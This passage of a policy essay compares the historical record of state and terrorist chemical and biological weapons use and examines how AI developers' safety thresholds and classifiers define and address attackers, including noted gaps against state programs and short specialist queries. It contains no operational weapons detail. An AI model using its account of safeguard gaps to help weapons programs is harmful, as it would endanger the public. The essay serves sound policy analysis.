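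Bergen still worries that AI and synthetic biology could lower the barriers that stopped earlier groups. He finds the present alarm more credible than the alarm of 2002 because it comes from the heads of AI companies rather than politicians. This is a weak reason, because those executives gain when people think their products are powerful, and they have no special knowledge of terrorists. His better evidence is a test that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published in July 2026. When asked about these weapons, 15 of the 27 AI models tested gave information that went beyond what was publicly available.

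### What Aum's failure can prove

Aum has become the standard example in arguments against worrying about bioterrorism. The argument is that if a rich cult with trained scientists and a leader who wanted mass death could not make a biological weapon work, nobody without a government behind them is likely to. Marshall and Antonia Juelich attacked this reasoning in War on the Rocks in November 2026, drawing on interviews with former members and on the Center for a New American Security's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which came out of a multi-year project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Ovchinsky (2026) retells their article in Russian in *ИИ и биотерроризм*.

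They argue first that Aum lacked the right experts. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological program, had studied veterinary medicine and never finished his graduate degree in virology. Most of Aum's biological work involved bacteria and toxins, about which he knew much less. He gave important jobs to members with no training in biology, and people without engineering skills improvised the equipment. So the fact that Aum had biologists tells us little about whether it had the skills it needed.

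The cult was also badly run. Secrecy kept members from consulting people who might have helped them. Members referred decisions to leaders who could not judge them, and rival teams pushed projects forward without testing them properly. When commercial equipment would have taken two months to arrive, the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, told members to build their own, and it kept breaking down. Al-Qaeda also tried a shortcut to a weapons program by recruiting a microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, but he complained about the lack of money, staff and time, and was unwilling to do any laboratory work himself.

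Marshall and Juelich think AI could help a future group with both kinds of problem. Their evidence about organisation comes from Juelich's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. Its factions set up specialised units that use AI to answer difficult questions, pass on instructions and work out why an operation failed. In a later article, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that the group has made AI part of both combat and daily life. None of this involved biological or chemical weapons, but it does show that an insurgent group can organise itself around AI advice, which many people would have doubted.

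One failed program is thin evidence about all future ones, but it is still some evidence, because several of Aum's faults come with being an illegal organisation, which has to keep secrets and worry about the police. An AI model might have answered the questions that Endo could not, but it's less clear that it would have persuaded Asahara to wait two months. Aum also learned little from its failures, and Bleek concludes that they did not deter it. Such persistence is alarming only in a group that can correct its mistakes.

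If better tools make Aum's failure a poor guide to what the next cult could do, they also make the Soviet Union's slow progress with engineered strains a poor guide to what the next state program could do.

### Japan, Rhodesia and Syria

Of three further state programs, Japan's is the most important to this comparison because it is the only clear case of a government using biological weapons against people on a large scale. From the 1930s until 1945, the Japanese army ran a network of biological warfare units in occupied China. Its centre was Unit 731, near Harbin, under the army doctor Shiro Ishii. According to testimony at a Soviet trial in 1949, at least 3,000 prisoners died there in experiments.

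The army also spread plague, cholera and other diseases among Chinese civilians. Plague killed about a hundred people at Ningbo in 1940. Later campaigns were larger, and estimates of the total dead range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. Historians will probably never narrow that range much, because war, hunger and ordinary epidemics were killing people in the same places, and the Japanese army blew up its buildings and destroyed records as it retreated. American officials then gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in exchange for their data. In 2002, a Tokyo court accepted that Japan had waged biological warfare in China but refused the victims compensation.

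Disease also reportedly spread to Japanese troops during the 1942 campaign and killed many of them, so the aiming problem that Olvera's specialists describe is at least that old.

Rhodesia, the white-minority state that became Zimbabwe in 1980, ran a far smaller program that needed only a few people and very little money. In the second half of the 1970s, its security services poisoned clothing, food and drink, mostly with ordinary toxic chemicals, and arranged for them to reach guerrillas. Estimates of the number killed range from several hundred to more than a thousand, but the records are incomplete, and the people who ran the program had good reasons to destroy them.

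Rhodesia also had an anthrax outbreak from 1978 to 1980, with more than 10,000 human cases and close to 200 deaths. Some researchers suspect that the government caused it, which would make it the largest biological attack since 1945. But the war had wrecked veterinary services, which could explain how a disease of cattle got out of control, and nobody has settled the matter.

Syria is the most recent case of large-scale use. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. The American government estimated that 1,429 people died, while French intelligence could confirm at least 281 deaths. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who fired the rockets. Most governments and independent investigators blamed the Syrian army, while Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

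Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and had dropped chlorine on several towns. Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks in the war and attributed about 98% of them to the government and almost all the rest to the Islamic State. The war is about as direct a comparison of a state with a terrorist army as history offers, because both used chemical weapons in the same country at the same time.

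### The two records compared

The table starts in 1928, so it leaves out the First World War, in which gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers. It also leaves out the gas chambers of the Holocaust, which historians usually treat separately from chemical warfare. Including either would make the states' share far larger.

| Actor | Weapons | Estimated spending | Deaths | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
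| Japan, 1930s to 1945 | Mainly biological, some chemical | No reliable figure | At least 3,000 prisoners; tens to hundreds of thousands of civilians | High on the attacks, low on the total |
| Soviet Union, 1928 to 1992 | Biological | $35 billion | 66 to 68, from the Sverdlovsk leak | High on the leak; no established use in war |
| Iraq, 1983 to 1988 | Chemical | No reliable figure | 5,000 to 20,000 Iranians; 3,200 to 5,000 people at Halabja; others in Kurdish villages | High on who did it, moderate on the total |
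| Iraq, to 1991 | Biological | $80 million | None known | High that Iraq had the weapons |
| Rhodesia, late 1970s | Mainly chemical poisons | Very small | Several hundred to more than 1,000; anthrax deaths disputed | Low |
| South Africa, from 1981 | Chemical and biological | $30 million (biological) | Few proven; about 200 prisoner killings alleged | Low |
| Syria, 2012 to 2018 | Chemical | No reliable figure | About 1,500, most of them at Ghouta | High on use, moderate on the total |
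| Rajneesh commune, 1984 | Biological | Very small | None | High |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990 to 1995 | Chemical and biological | $60 million (all weapons) | A little over 20, all chemical | High |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Biological | No known budget | 5 | High on the deaths; the suspect never stood trial |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State, 2006 to 2017 | Chemical | No reliable figure | Few from the chemicals themselves | Moderate |

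Even without Japan, states have killed far more people with these weapons than non-state groups have. The lowest figures for Iraq and Syria add up to nearly 10,000 deaths, roughly 300 times the total for all the non-state cases.

The spending figures need more caution than the death figures. Those for the Soviet, Iraqi and South African biological programs are estimates associated with Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies why weapons programs succeed and fail. No published Soviet budget exists to check the $35 billion against. As a rough test, dividing it among the 60,000 people who, according to Alibek, took part in the program, over the twenty years from 1972 to 1992, gives about $29,000 per person per year. That is far too high for Soviet wages alone, but the money also paid for building and equipping dozens of sites, so the total is conceivable. Alibek's staff number is loose and converting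 Soviet prices into dollars is partly guesswork, so the $35 billion gives only a sense of scale.

The South African figure is uncertain because Project Coast's front companies were so hard to supervise that nobody can say how much of the money went into weapons work. Iraq's $80 million covers only its biological program, and the chemical weapons that caused the deaths must have cost much more.

Aum spent about $60 million on all its weapons and never produced a biological agent that hurt anyone, while Iraq spent about $80 million on biological weapons and had filled warheads and bombs by 1991. If these estimates are roughly right, money does not explain the difference. As a state, Iraq had advantages that Aum could not buy. It could run a factory in the open, import equipment as a government, and work without fear of the police.

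Spending is also a poor guide to harm. The most expensive program in the table killed fewer than 70 people, all by accident, while one of the cheapest killed hundreds.

### How much the comparison depends on what is counted

The 300-to-1 ratio is weak evidence about whether states or terrorists would be more likely to start an epidemic with a virus engineered using AI. It comes almost entirely from the use of mustard gas and nerve agents, which are not contagious. Iraq was able to kill with them because it had an air force, artillery and years of war in which to use both.

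If that person removes chemical weapons and everything before 1945, the deadliest confirmed state incident left is the Sverdlovsk leak, which killed 66 to 68 people. The only non-state deaths left are the five from the anthrax letters. Removing accidents as well leaves the states with Markov, perhaps some of South Africa's poisonings, and whatever share of Rhodesia's dead a biological agent killed. The two totals are then about equal, and both are tiny. If the anthrax letters also count as state deaths because the anthrax probably came from an Army laboratory, non-state actors have killed no one with biological weapons since 1975.

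Depending on which part of the record is considered, either states did overwhelmingly more harm than terrorists or hardly anyone did any. This is the reference class problem again, and the choice of class should depend on what someone is trying to predict. For a chemical attack on soldiers or civilians in a war, the relevant figure is the large ratio of state to terrorist harm. For an engineered epidemic, no reference class contains a confirmed example by states or terrorists.

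The number of cases is also very small. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the anthrax letters, so one more or one fewer would change the base rate by half. There is a little more evidence on states. Around twenty governments have had biological weapons programs at some point, but only Japan used its weapons against people on a large scale.

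People often take the rarity of attacks as a sign that few people want to commit them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedical science, yet biological attacks almost never happen. How reassuring this is depends on how many of those people could carry one out. Two specialists gave Olvera estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey, of the RAND Corporation, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague started from a larger population and estimated 40 to 70.

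Sharkey's and Montague's estimates fit the historical record equally well. If Sharkey is right, thousands of capable people have chosen not to attack anyone, and malicious experts must be very rare. If Montague is right, there have been no attacks mainly because almost nobody can carry one out, and a technology that made many more people capable would take away much of the protection.

The absence of a very rare kind of disaster is also weak evidence about how likely it is. Righetti puts the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at about 0.15% a year without further help from AI. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such epidemic in forty years is about 94% (0.9985^40). At 1% a year, which is closer to what he expects once AI can coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, the chance would still be 67%. Forty years without such an epidemic is therefore weak evidence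 for choosing between the two estimates, although one is almost seven times the other.

That calculation also helps the critics. If there was a 2% chance in any given year that the Soviet leadership would use its biological weapons, twenty years would still probably have passed without an attack. Biopreparat matters because a single decision to use its weapons could have killed more people than every other case in the table. A count of its actual victims leaves out nearly all of that risk.

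Arguing from disasters that never happened is risky because the same argument works for almost any disaster. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that discussion of unconventional weapons has become fantastical and that nightmare scenarios now distort policy. Their complaint is weaker against a large Soviet attack than against an epidemic started by a lone novice. Neither has happened, but the Soviet attack was much closer to happening. The Soviet Union had tested agents, trained staff and built working factories, so an attack required only an order, while a novice would need a long series of successes that no novice has ever achieved.

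Some of the evidence about states is old, which is a fair objection to relying on it. Unit 731 closed eighty years ago, the Soviet Union, which ran Biopreparat, no longer exists, and most governments have since accepted treaties against these weapons. But the Soviet Union built most of its biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and Syria used chlorine as recently as 2018, five years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

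The most serious objection is that states tend to hold back from using these weapons, because the critics' own cases show this. Historians have not established that the Soviet Union used its stockpile in any war, and Iraq kept its biological weapons in reserve in 1991. Governments have reason to hold back because an enemy can strike their cities and leaders, and a contagious disease would spread to their own people. Vaccinating those people first would reveal the government's plans. Aum's leaders wanted an apocalypse and had no such reason to hold back. A terrorist with a working biological weapon might therefore be much more likely to use it than a government.

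The pattern of state use fits this explanation only in part. States used these weapons against China in the 1940s, the Iranians, the Kurds, the Syrian rebels and the guerrillas in Rhodesia, none of whom could retaliate in kind on a scale that would hurt the attacker. Deterrence seems to have protected countries with powerful armies or allies, and to have done very little for anyone else. It also does nothing to prevent accidents, such as the one in the Soviet weapons program that killed people in Sverdlovsk in April 1979. The same program held smallpox, which could have spread much further in an accident.

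## Who is the attacker in AI misuse models, and why?

AI companies consider attackers other than amateurs when they plan for chemical and biological misuse, but until 2026 they designed most of their safeguards to stop amateurs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named state programs in its safety policy for eleven months before switching to a vaguer term. Critics are therefore largely right about safeguards and published risk estimates, but wrong if they mean developers have never thought about governments.

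### How companies describe the attacker

The largest developers publish policies that set thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI distinguish known weapons, which people have made before, from novel weapons, which someone would design to be worse than any made before.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. It crosses the second if it can replace one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists whom a "well-resourced team" would otherwise have to recruit.

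Anthropic's example of such a team is a program with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The budgets of Iraq's and South Africa's biological programs would fit that description. Aum Shinrikyo also had the money but lacked the experts. The Soviet program was much larger.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework similarly rates a model's capability as "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The framework rates capability as "Critical" if the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can carry out the whole process of creating a threat without people. In 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats" (quoted in Righetti).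 OpenAI doesn't specify who employs the expert in the "Critical" definition, so the expert could work for a government.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 classifies attackers by their resources. Its threshold for these weapons concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors", and the framework has no separate threshold for actors with more resources. A poor government might count as medium-resourced, but a program like the Soviet one clearly would not.

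### When Anthropic named state programs

Anthropic added a threshold for state programs in March 2025, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The May 2025 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) set this threshold at the ability to substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" that already had expert teams. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The help could include new designs, but also speeding up existing work or greatly reducing technical barriers. If Claude helped a government produce a well-known nerve agent much faster, that could have met the definition.

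The threshold had little practical effect. Anthropic expected a model that crossed it to need a tier of protection called ASL-4, but it had not yet defined that tier. The tier below, ASL-3, was meant to prevent misuse and the theft of model weights by non-state attackers.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, dropped the reference to states. Its new example of an attacker was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the weapon had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new thresholds also left out nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold again in May, adding the wording about scarce experts and lowering the required damage to a level comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19.

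Dropping the word "state" is defensible, because a cult with twenty good biologists could be as dangerous as a small government program, and a threshold limited to governments would not cover it. But after the rewrite, a government that uses AI to make a known weapon no longer fits either threshold, because its staff have more than basic training and its weapon isn't novel.

Nearly all the deaths that states have caused with these weapons fall into that gap, because Japan, Iraq and Syria all used known agents. None of them needed AI, so the gap may matter less than the death toll suggests, but the deadliest cases in the historical record still fit neither threshold.

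Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, has a related complaint about the newest wording. He thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about Anthropic looking only at it. His concern applies especially to a large state program, which already employs the experts and would want other things from AI, such as speed.

Anthropic still mentions states elsewhere in the policy. The July version has a threshold for AI that automates research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But for now, Anthropic checks the threshold only against AI research.

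| Policy | Attacker at the lower threshold | Attacker at the higher threshold | Names states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Moderately resourced state programs | Yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Teams with moderate resources and expert support | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Well-resourced teams that lack a world-leading specialist | No |
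| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic technical background | Experts, or a model working without people | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | None | No |

### Which attacker Anthropic's safeguards addressed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains the reasoning behind the two thresholds. It attributes the known-weapons threat to individuals or small groups with limited resources, and the novel-weapons threat to "moderately well-resourced programs". Anthropic notes that treaties ban such programs, but that "there is credible evidence" some operate in secret.

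To justify taking the novel-weapons threat seriously, Anthropic cites nine pages of the US State Department's 2025 report on compliance with arms control treaties. The State Department has judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs, and it has raised concerns about China and Iran. So although Anthropic uses the neutral phrase "threat actors", the evidence it cites here is about states.

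At that time, however, Anthropic's strongest safeguards dealt with known weapons. The most important were classifiers, separate systems that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Anthropic wrote that it had aimed these specifically at known weapons and had not yet extended them to all the uses that might matter for novel ones. The only safeguard it listed for novel weapons was continued monitoring of what its models could do.

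Anthropic nevertheless rated the remaining risk slightly higher for novel weapons (low, with substantial uncertainty) than for known weapons ("very low but not negligible"). Some of the difference comes from the safeguards, because Anthropic was rating the risk left once they were in place.

Anthropic's main justification was that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet give well-resourced attackers substantial help with novel weapons. In one test of this, experts with doctorates used the model to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and their plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the danger.

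That trial is evidence about expert uplift, but it doesn't reproduce the conditions of a state program, which would also have dedicated laboratories, unpublished results and colleagues to ask. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most for novel weapons.

The other justification was that blocking everything that might help a specialist design a novel weapon would also block a lot of useful biology. Anthropic was not sure it could make the risk very low in any way that would be worth the loss to society. This trade-off may explain the focus on amateurs better than any theory about who is most dangerous. A beginner who asks how to make a known pathogen is fairly easy to distinguish from a working scientist, but a weapons scientist may ask exactly the same questions as a vaccine researcher.

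The assumption that the attacker is a beginner also influenced how Anthropic judged its safeguards. It expected non-experts to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on preventing sustained help. It admitted that it would be less confident in the safeguards if short conversations turned out to be enough. They might be enough for a specialist with one specific problem.

Anthropic set its security against theft in a similar way. It thought most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its best-protected models, but it did not extend that judgement to sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

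The US government was also a customer. Anthropic offers Claude without the classifiers to people with US Secret and Top Secret clearances, on isolated government networks. It notes that millions of people hold such clearances and argues that the government's continuing checks on them control the risk, although Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, also held a security clearance.

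### What changed during 2026

Anthropic's focus on amateurs weakened as its models improved. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. It found this much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic introduced protections against both threats anyway. In September Anthropic reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and gave direct access only to people and organisations it had vetted.

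That month, Anthropic also said the older safeguards on its 2025 models were "directed mostly at preventing access to content that might uplift novices", according to WDBO, a radio station in Orlando. Anthropic said those models were too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, so it had seen less need for stricter safeguards.

State attackers also appear in Anthropic's plans for testing its classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal from February to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic hoped the method could eventually keep it ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors". It announced in October that it had met the February goal with an automated system.

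Anthropic measured success against the hundreds of outside hackers in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses. Doing as well as those hackers is an achievement, but it is weak evidence about a government team that works full time on one target and has no interest in the reward.

### Why research began with the lone attacker

Outside research has had a similar focus, and Righetti is unusually open about the reasons. He chose epidemics partly because they can kill more than 100,000 people, which few other biological attacks could do. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI has more room to make a difference. He sets aside state programs and well-resourced groups that want to use anthrax as a weapon, leaving both for separate study.

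Because he left those out, Righetti suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at a given level of ability. People who quote only the headline number can easily lose that qualification. His estimate is one of the few detailed public ones, and Anthropic cited it in February as preliminary evidence that AI could make terrorist attacks more likely. That is a fair use of the study because it concerns the same kind of attacker.

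Anthropic gives no numerical estimate for novel weapons. A well-resourced group would have to try to design an unprecedented weapon, succeed, and then release it on purpose or by accident. Anthropic thinks each step is plausible but the whole sequence is highly unlikely. The attempt may be the most likely step, because the Soviet Union spent years trying to engineer worse strains and Anthropic cites evidence of secret programs today. But there is no public proof that any of today's programs is meant to produce something worse than COVID-19.

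*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) acknowledged that some governments still had biological weapons programs, but suggested that "a more significant risk may come from non-state actors", such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Islamic State or disturbed individuals, because advances in AI and biotechnology would spread abilities that had once required a government. The paper appeared when chatbots were much weaker. Its argument is a prediction about who would gain access to the technology, so the historical record could not have settled it.

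The focus on terrorists is also older than modern AI. After the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters, American spending on civilian biodefence rose from hundreds of millions of dollars a year to several billion. In 2004, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. In 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and that they were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. Many of the biosecurity specialists who later advised AI companies had trained or worked in a field shaped by these concerns. They probably brought some of its assumptions with them, although this is hard to prove and the developers give other reasons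 for focusing on terrorists.

### Hersman and Nelson's criticism, and Mauroni's reply

Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson made the best-known version of the complaint in *Time* on 12 February 2026. Hersman used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson works on biosecurity at a British think tank. They argue that concentrating on individuals "leaves state-based and terrorist group threats dangerously under-examined", so their complaint covers organisations like Aum as well as governments.

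The idea of a lone attacker can be persuasive. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a White House office building to brief officials, and said that a chatbot had helped him identify the ingredients for a pandemic. Such a demonstration shows what one person might do with a chatbot. It would be much harder to demonstrate in a meeting what a government program gains from AI.

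Hersman and Nelson also object to the choice of weapon. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but don't report whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. Anthropic explained the same month that it gave pandemics priority over chemical weapons because reaching a catastrophic scale with chemical weapons would probably take many smaller attacks, giving the authorities chances to detect them. That seems right for a terrorist cell, but much less so for a government. Iraq went on using chemical weapons for years after UN investigators confirmed that it had used them.

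The criticism slightly overstated the problem with the policies in force, because Anthropic's policy still had its threshold for state programs on the day the criticism appeared. A rewrite of the policy removed that threshold twelve days later. The criticism was more accurate about safeguards.

In his reply, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni, who has written about unconventional weapons policy for many years, says he thinks both threats are exaggerated. He grants that an AI model without safeguards could help a lone attacker with some stages of the work. But he thinks that getting a suitable strain and spreading it effectively would remain big obstacles, and that an angry loner would find it much easier to buy a rifle. He relies partly on a 2005 study by Milton Leitenberg, who accused earlier writers on bioterrorism of using spurious statistics and grossly exaggerating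 its feasibility.

Mauroni asks why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would want AI to design a novel agent when older ones such as anthrax and plague would serve them well. He adds that an unengineered agent might be harder to trace to its maker.

The Soviet record is a problem for this argument. By the 1970s Soviet scientists had worked with anthrax, plague and other traditional agents for decades, yet the leadership still paid for a huge effort to engineer new strains, partly because of Ovchinnikov's funding pitch. Governments can pursue weapons they have no military need for. But the engineered strains never entered the stockpile, so Mauroni may still be right about what a government would actually use.

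He also considers only one way a state might use AI. A program that sticks to anthrax could still use help with routine laboratory problems, paperwork or buying equipment without attracting attention. If he is right that states prefer known agents, the gap in Anthropic's thresholds becomes more important, because they cover expert attackers only when the weapon is novel.

Mauroni recommends gathering intelligence on the particular states and groups that might want such weapons, and improving laboratory security, instead of regulating AI. He also doubts that companies and governments will ever form the partnership Hersman and Nelson propose, in which their security-cleared staff would share information.

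### Five reasons for focusing on lone attackers

Companies and researchers defend the focus on lone attackers with some combination of five reasons:

1. Lone attackers have the most to gain from AI, because they start with the least.
2. There are far more potential lone attackers than governments.
3. Governments have reasons to hold back, such as fear of retaliation.
4. A company can refuse to help an amateur, but a government may be able to steal a model or build its own.
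5. Companies lack the secret intelligence they would need to understand state programs.

These reasons concern different questions. Deterrence affects how likely a government is to attack. The limits of a company's power affect what it should spend its effort on, even if governments were the greater danger. Someone could fully accept the argument about company power and still think that public risk estimates should include states. The claim about who gains most has to be tested against what AI can do for trained specialists, but public evidence is enough to examine the claims about numbers and intelligence.

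### Are lone attackers more numerous?

Potential lone attackers certainly outnumber governments. Righetti estimates that, without further help from AI, about 89,000 people could engineer a virus and avoid being stopped. The estimate rises to about 981,000 if AI can coach people through the laboratory work and the planning. There are fewer than 200 governments, and only around twenty have ever had a biological weapons program.

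But this compares people who could attack with governments that built weapons. Righetti's own figures show that almost none of those 981,000 people would ever try. He assumes that 20% of attacks become epidemics and puts the annual chance of an epidemic without further AI help at 0.15%. That implies a 0.75% chance of an attack in any year, or about one every 130 years. With AI coaching, the annual chance of an epidemic rises to 1.05%, which implies about a 5% chance of an attack, or one every 19 years.

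The US government believes that at least two countries now have offensive biological programs. If it is right, state programs outnumber the lone attackers who are both able to start an epidemic and trying to. Saying that there are more lone attackers is therefore a weak argument unless the speaker explains whether that means people with the ability or people with the intention. Outnumbering these attackers doesn't make states the greater danger, because a state may keep a program for decades without using its weapons.

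The large pool of potential attackers is a better argument for developers to build automatic protections that apply to every user, since nobody can investigate a million people. Intelligence agencies can at least try to watch a few state programs. In May 2025 Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it excluded insiders working for a foreign state from its ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the known-weapons threat depended on large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely through a widely usable jailbreak than through theft.

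Governments also train some of the lone attackers and terrorists that these models describe. Two examples are Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right that he mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, and the Islamic State's Abu Malik, both of whom worked for governments. Counting states and non-state attackers separately hides this connection.

### Do companies need secret intelligence?

Hersman and Nelson argue that companies and their advisers cannot close the gap alone because they "lack the classified intelligence" to understand the threats properly. They suspect this is also one reason some laboratories have retreated from their safety commitments.

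This is only a partly convincing explanation for leaving out states in particular. Hersman and Nelson apply the point to non-state threats as well. Companies have no more access to police files on terrorist cells than to intelligence on North Korea, yet they have written detailed threat models of terrorists. Evidently, they can make reasonable assumptions and test them without secret information.

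A lot of useful information about states is also public. The State Department publishes an unclassified version of its compliance report, which Anthropic cited. The Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs left enough evidence to describe what a state program needs, where it gets stuck and how governments hide it. A company could have built a threat model of a government program from those cases without classified documents.

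Secret intelligence would not necessarily be right either. Western agencies greatly underestimated the Soviet program and later overestimated Iraq's. A developer relying on either estimate would have planned for the wrong program.

Secret intelligence would matter most for identifying who the user is. Iraq and South Africa hid weapons work behind apparently civilian businesses. If a similar organisation opened an account with an AI company today, it would probably look like an ordinary research customer, and the company would need a government to reveal what it was. Intelligence might also show which technical problems hold a current program back, and therefore which tests are worth running. This helps explain why Anthropic calls its novel-weapons model "inherently uncertain".

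Companies have a record of what their users ask, which intelligence agencies lack. Hersman and Nelson make this point too, and it is the strongest part of their case for sharing information. A company that knows nothing about a customer might make little of a suspicious series of questions, and an agency that knows the customer may never see them.

### How far "neglected" is accurate

Government weapons programs have been neglected in published estimates and, up to early 2026, in Anthropic's safeguards. Righetti has estimated the probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic with help from AI, but no developer has published a comparable figure for a government program. By early 2026, Anthropic had identified a threat from secret programs but had done little about it beyond monitoring its models' abilities.

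The criticism is much less accurate about what developers have written. Anthropic had a threshold for state programs before Hersman and Nelson criticized the field, and still counts well-resourced teams as attackers. OpenAI has a threshold for experts. By mid-2026 Anthropic was also adding protections against well-resourced attackers, although its models had not yet crossed the relevant threshold.

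Anthropic's classifiers also offer some protection against governments, whether or not it designed them to. They respond mainly to what a user asks, so they would block a state chemist with an ordinary account just as they would block a student. Developers have left out governments that use AI to make weapons people already know how to make, which is a narrower omission than the critics suggest. How serious it is depends on how much an experienced weapons program could gain from AI.

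## Does AI help a state program more than a lone attacker?

Nobody has measured how much AI helps a state weapons program, so the evidence has to come from trials with students, biologists and chemists. Those trials suggest that current models improve the written plans of both beginners and experts, but help beginners much less with laboratory work. If that is right, the people who gain most already have a laboratory and the skill to use it, and governments can assemble teams of such people more easily than terrorists can. AI probably does little to raise a large state program's chance of making a known weapon, because the program could do that without AI, but it may save the program a lot of time and improve its chance of making a more harmful one.

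### Three views of who gains most

One view is that AI helps novices most because they know the least. A student who has never handled a virus could use almost any correct answer on the subject, while a virologist already knows many of the answers. Partly for this reason, AI companies wrote their early safety thresholds around non-experts.

Another view is that experts gain most because they can act on advice. An expert can ask a precise question, recognise a wrong answer, and quickly try out a right one. Similarly, coding assistants help software engineers far more than they help people who have never written code.

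Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that AI helps attackers of middling ability most. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, 2026), he drew on a 2024 paper he had co-written, which sorted attackers into novices, highly capable individuals, and groups at three levels of ability. He thinks novices mostly fail even with help, while the most capable groups can already do terrible things. The Soviet program could produce pandemic viruses in the 1980s, so AI would add little for a program like that unless it was trying to make something worse than any known virus. Wiblin recorded the interview in January, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.

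Moulange's "middle" includes both governments and individuals. His example of a highly capable individual is Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters. But he is also "deeply, deeply worried" about AI helping states, and he describes North Korea as a mid-tier state that cannot yet do everything older programs could. His argument is consistent with the view that the most dangerous user of AI is a government.

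He also suspects that researchers tested novices first partly because undergraduates are plentiful and cheap to recruit. That would explain why there is so much less evidence about everyone else, but it doesn't show that the novices' gains are small.

### Better odds and worse weapons

During the interview, Wiblin described an S-shaped curve that plots the chance of success against expertise. People with very little expertise fail whatever advice they get, and people with a great deal succeed without any. The curve is steepest in the middle, so the same amount of help makes the biggest difference to people with moderate expertise.

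A simple version of the curve shows that the three views conflict less than they seem to. In this version, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d)), where *s* is an attacker's skill and resources and *d* is the difficulty of the weapon. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose AI adds 1 to everyone's *s*. Before that addition, s − d for a known weapon is −6 for a novice, −0.5 for a skilled team and 4 for a large state program. A harder weapon adds 4.5 to *d*.

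| Attacker | Known weapon, without AI | Known weapon, with AI | Harder weapon, without AI | Harder weapon, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.25% | 0.67% | 0.003% | 0.007% |
| Skilled team | 38% | 62% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Large state program | 98.2% | 99.3% | 38% | 62% |

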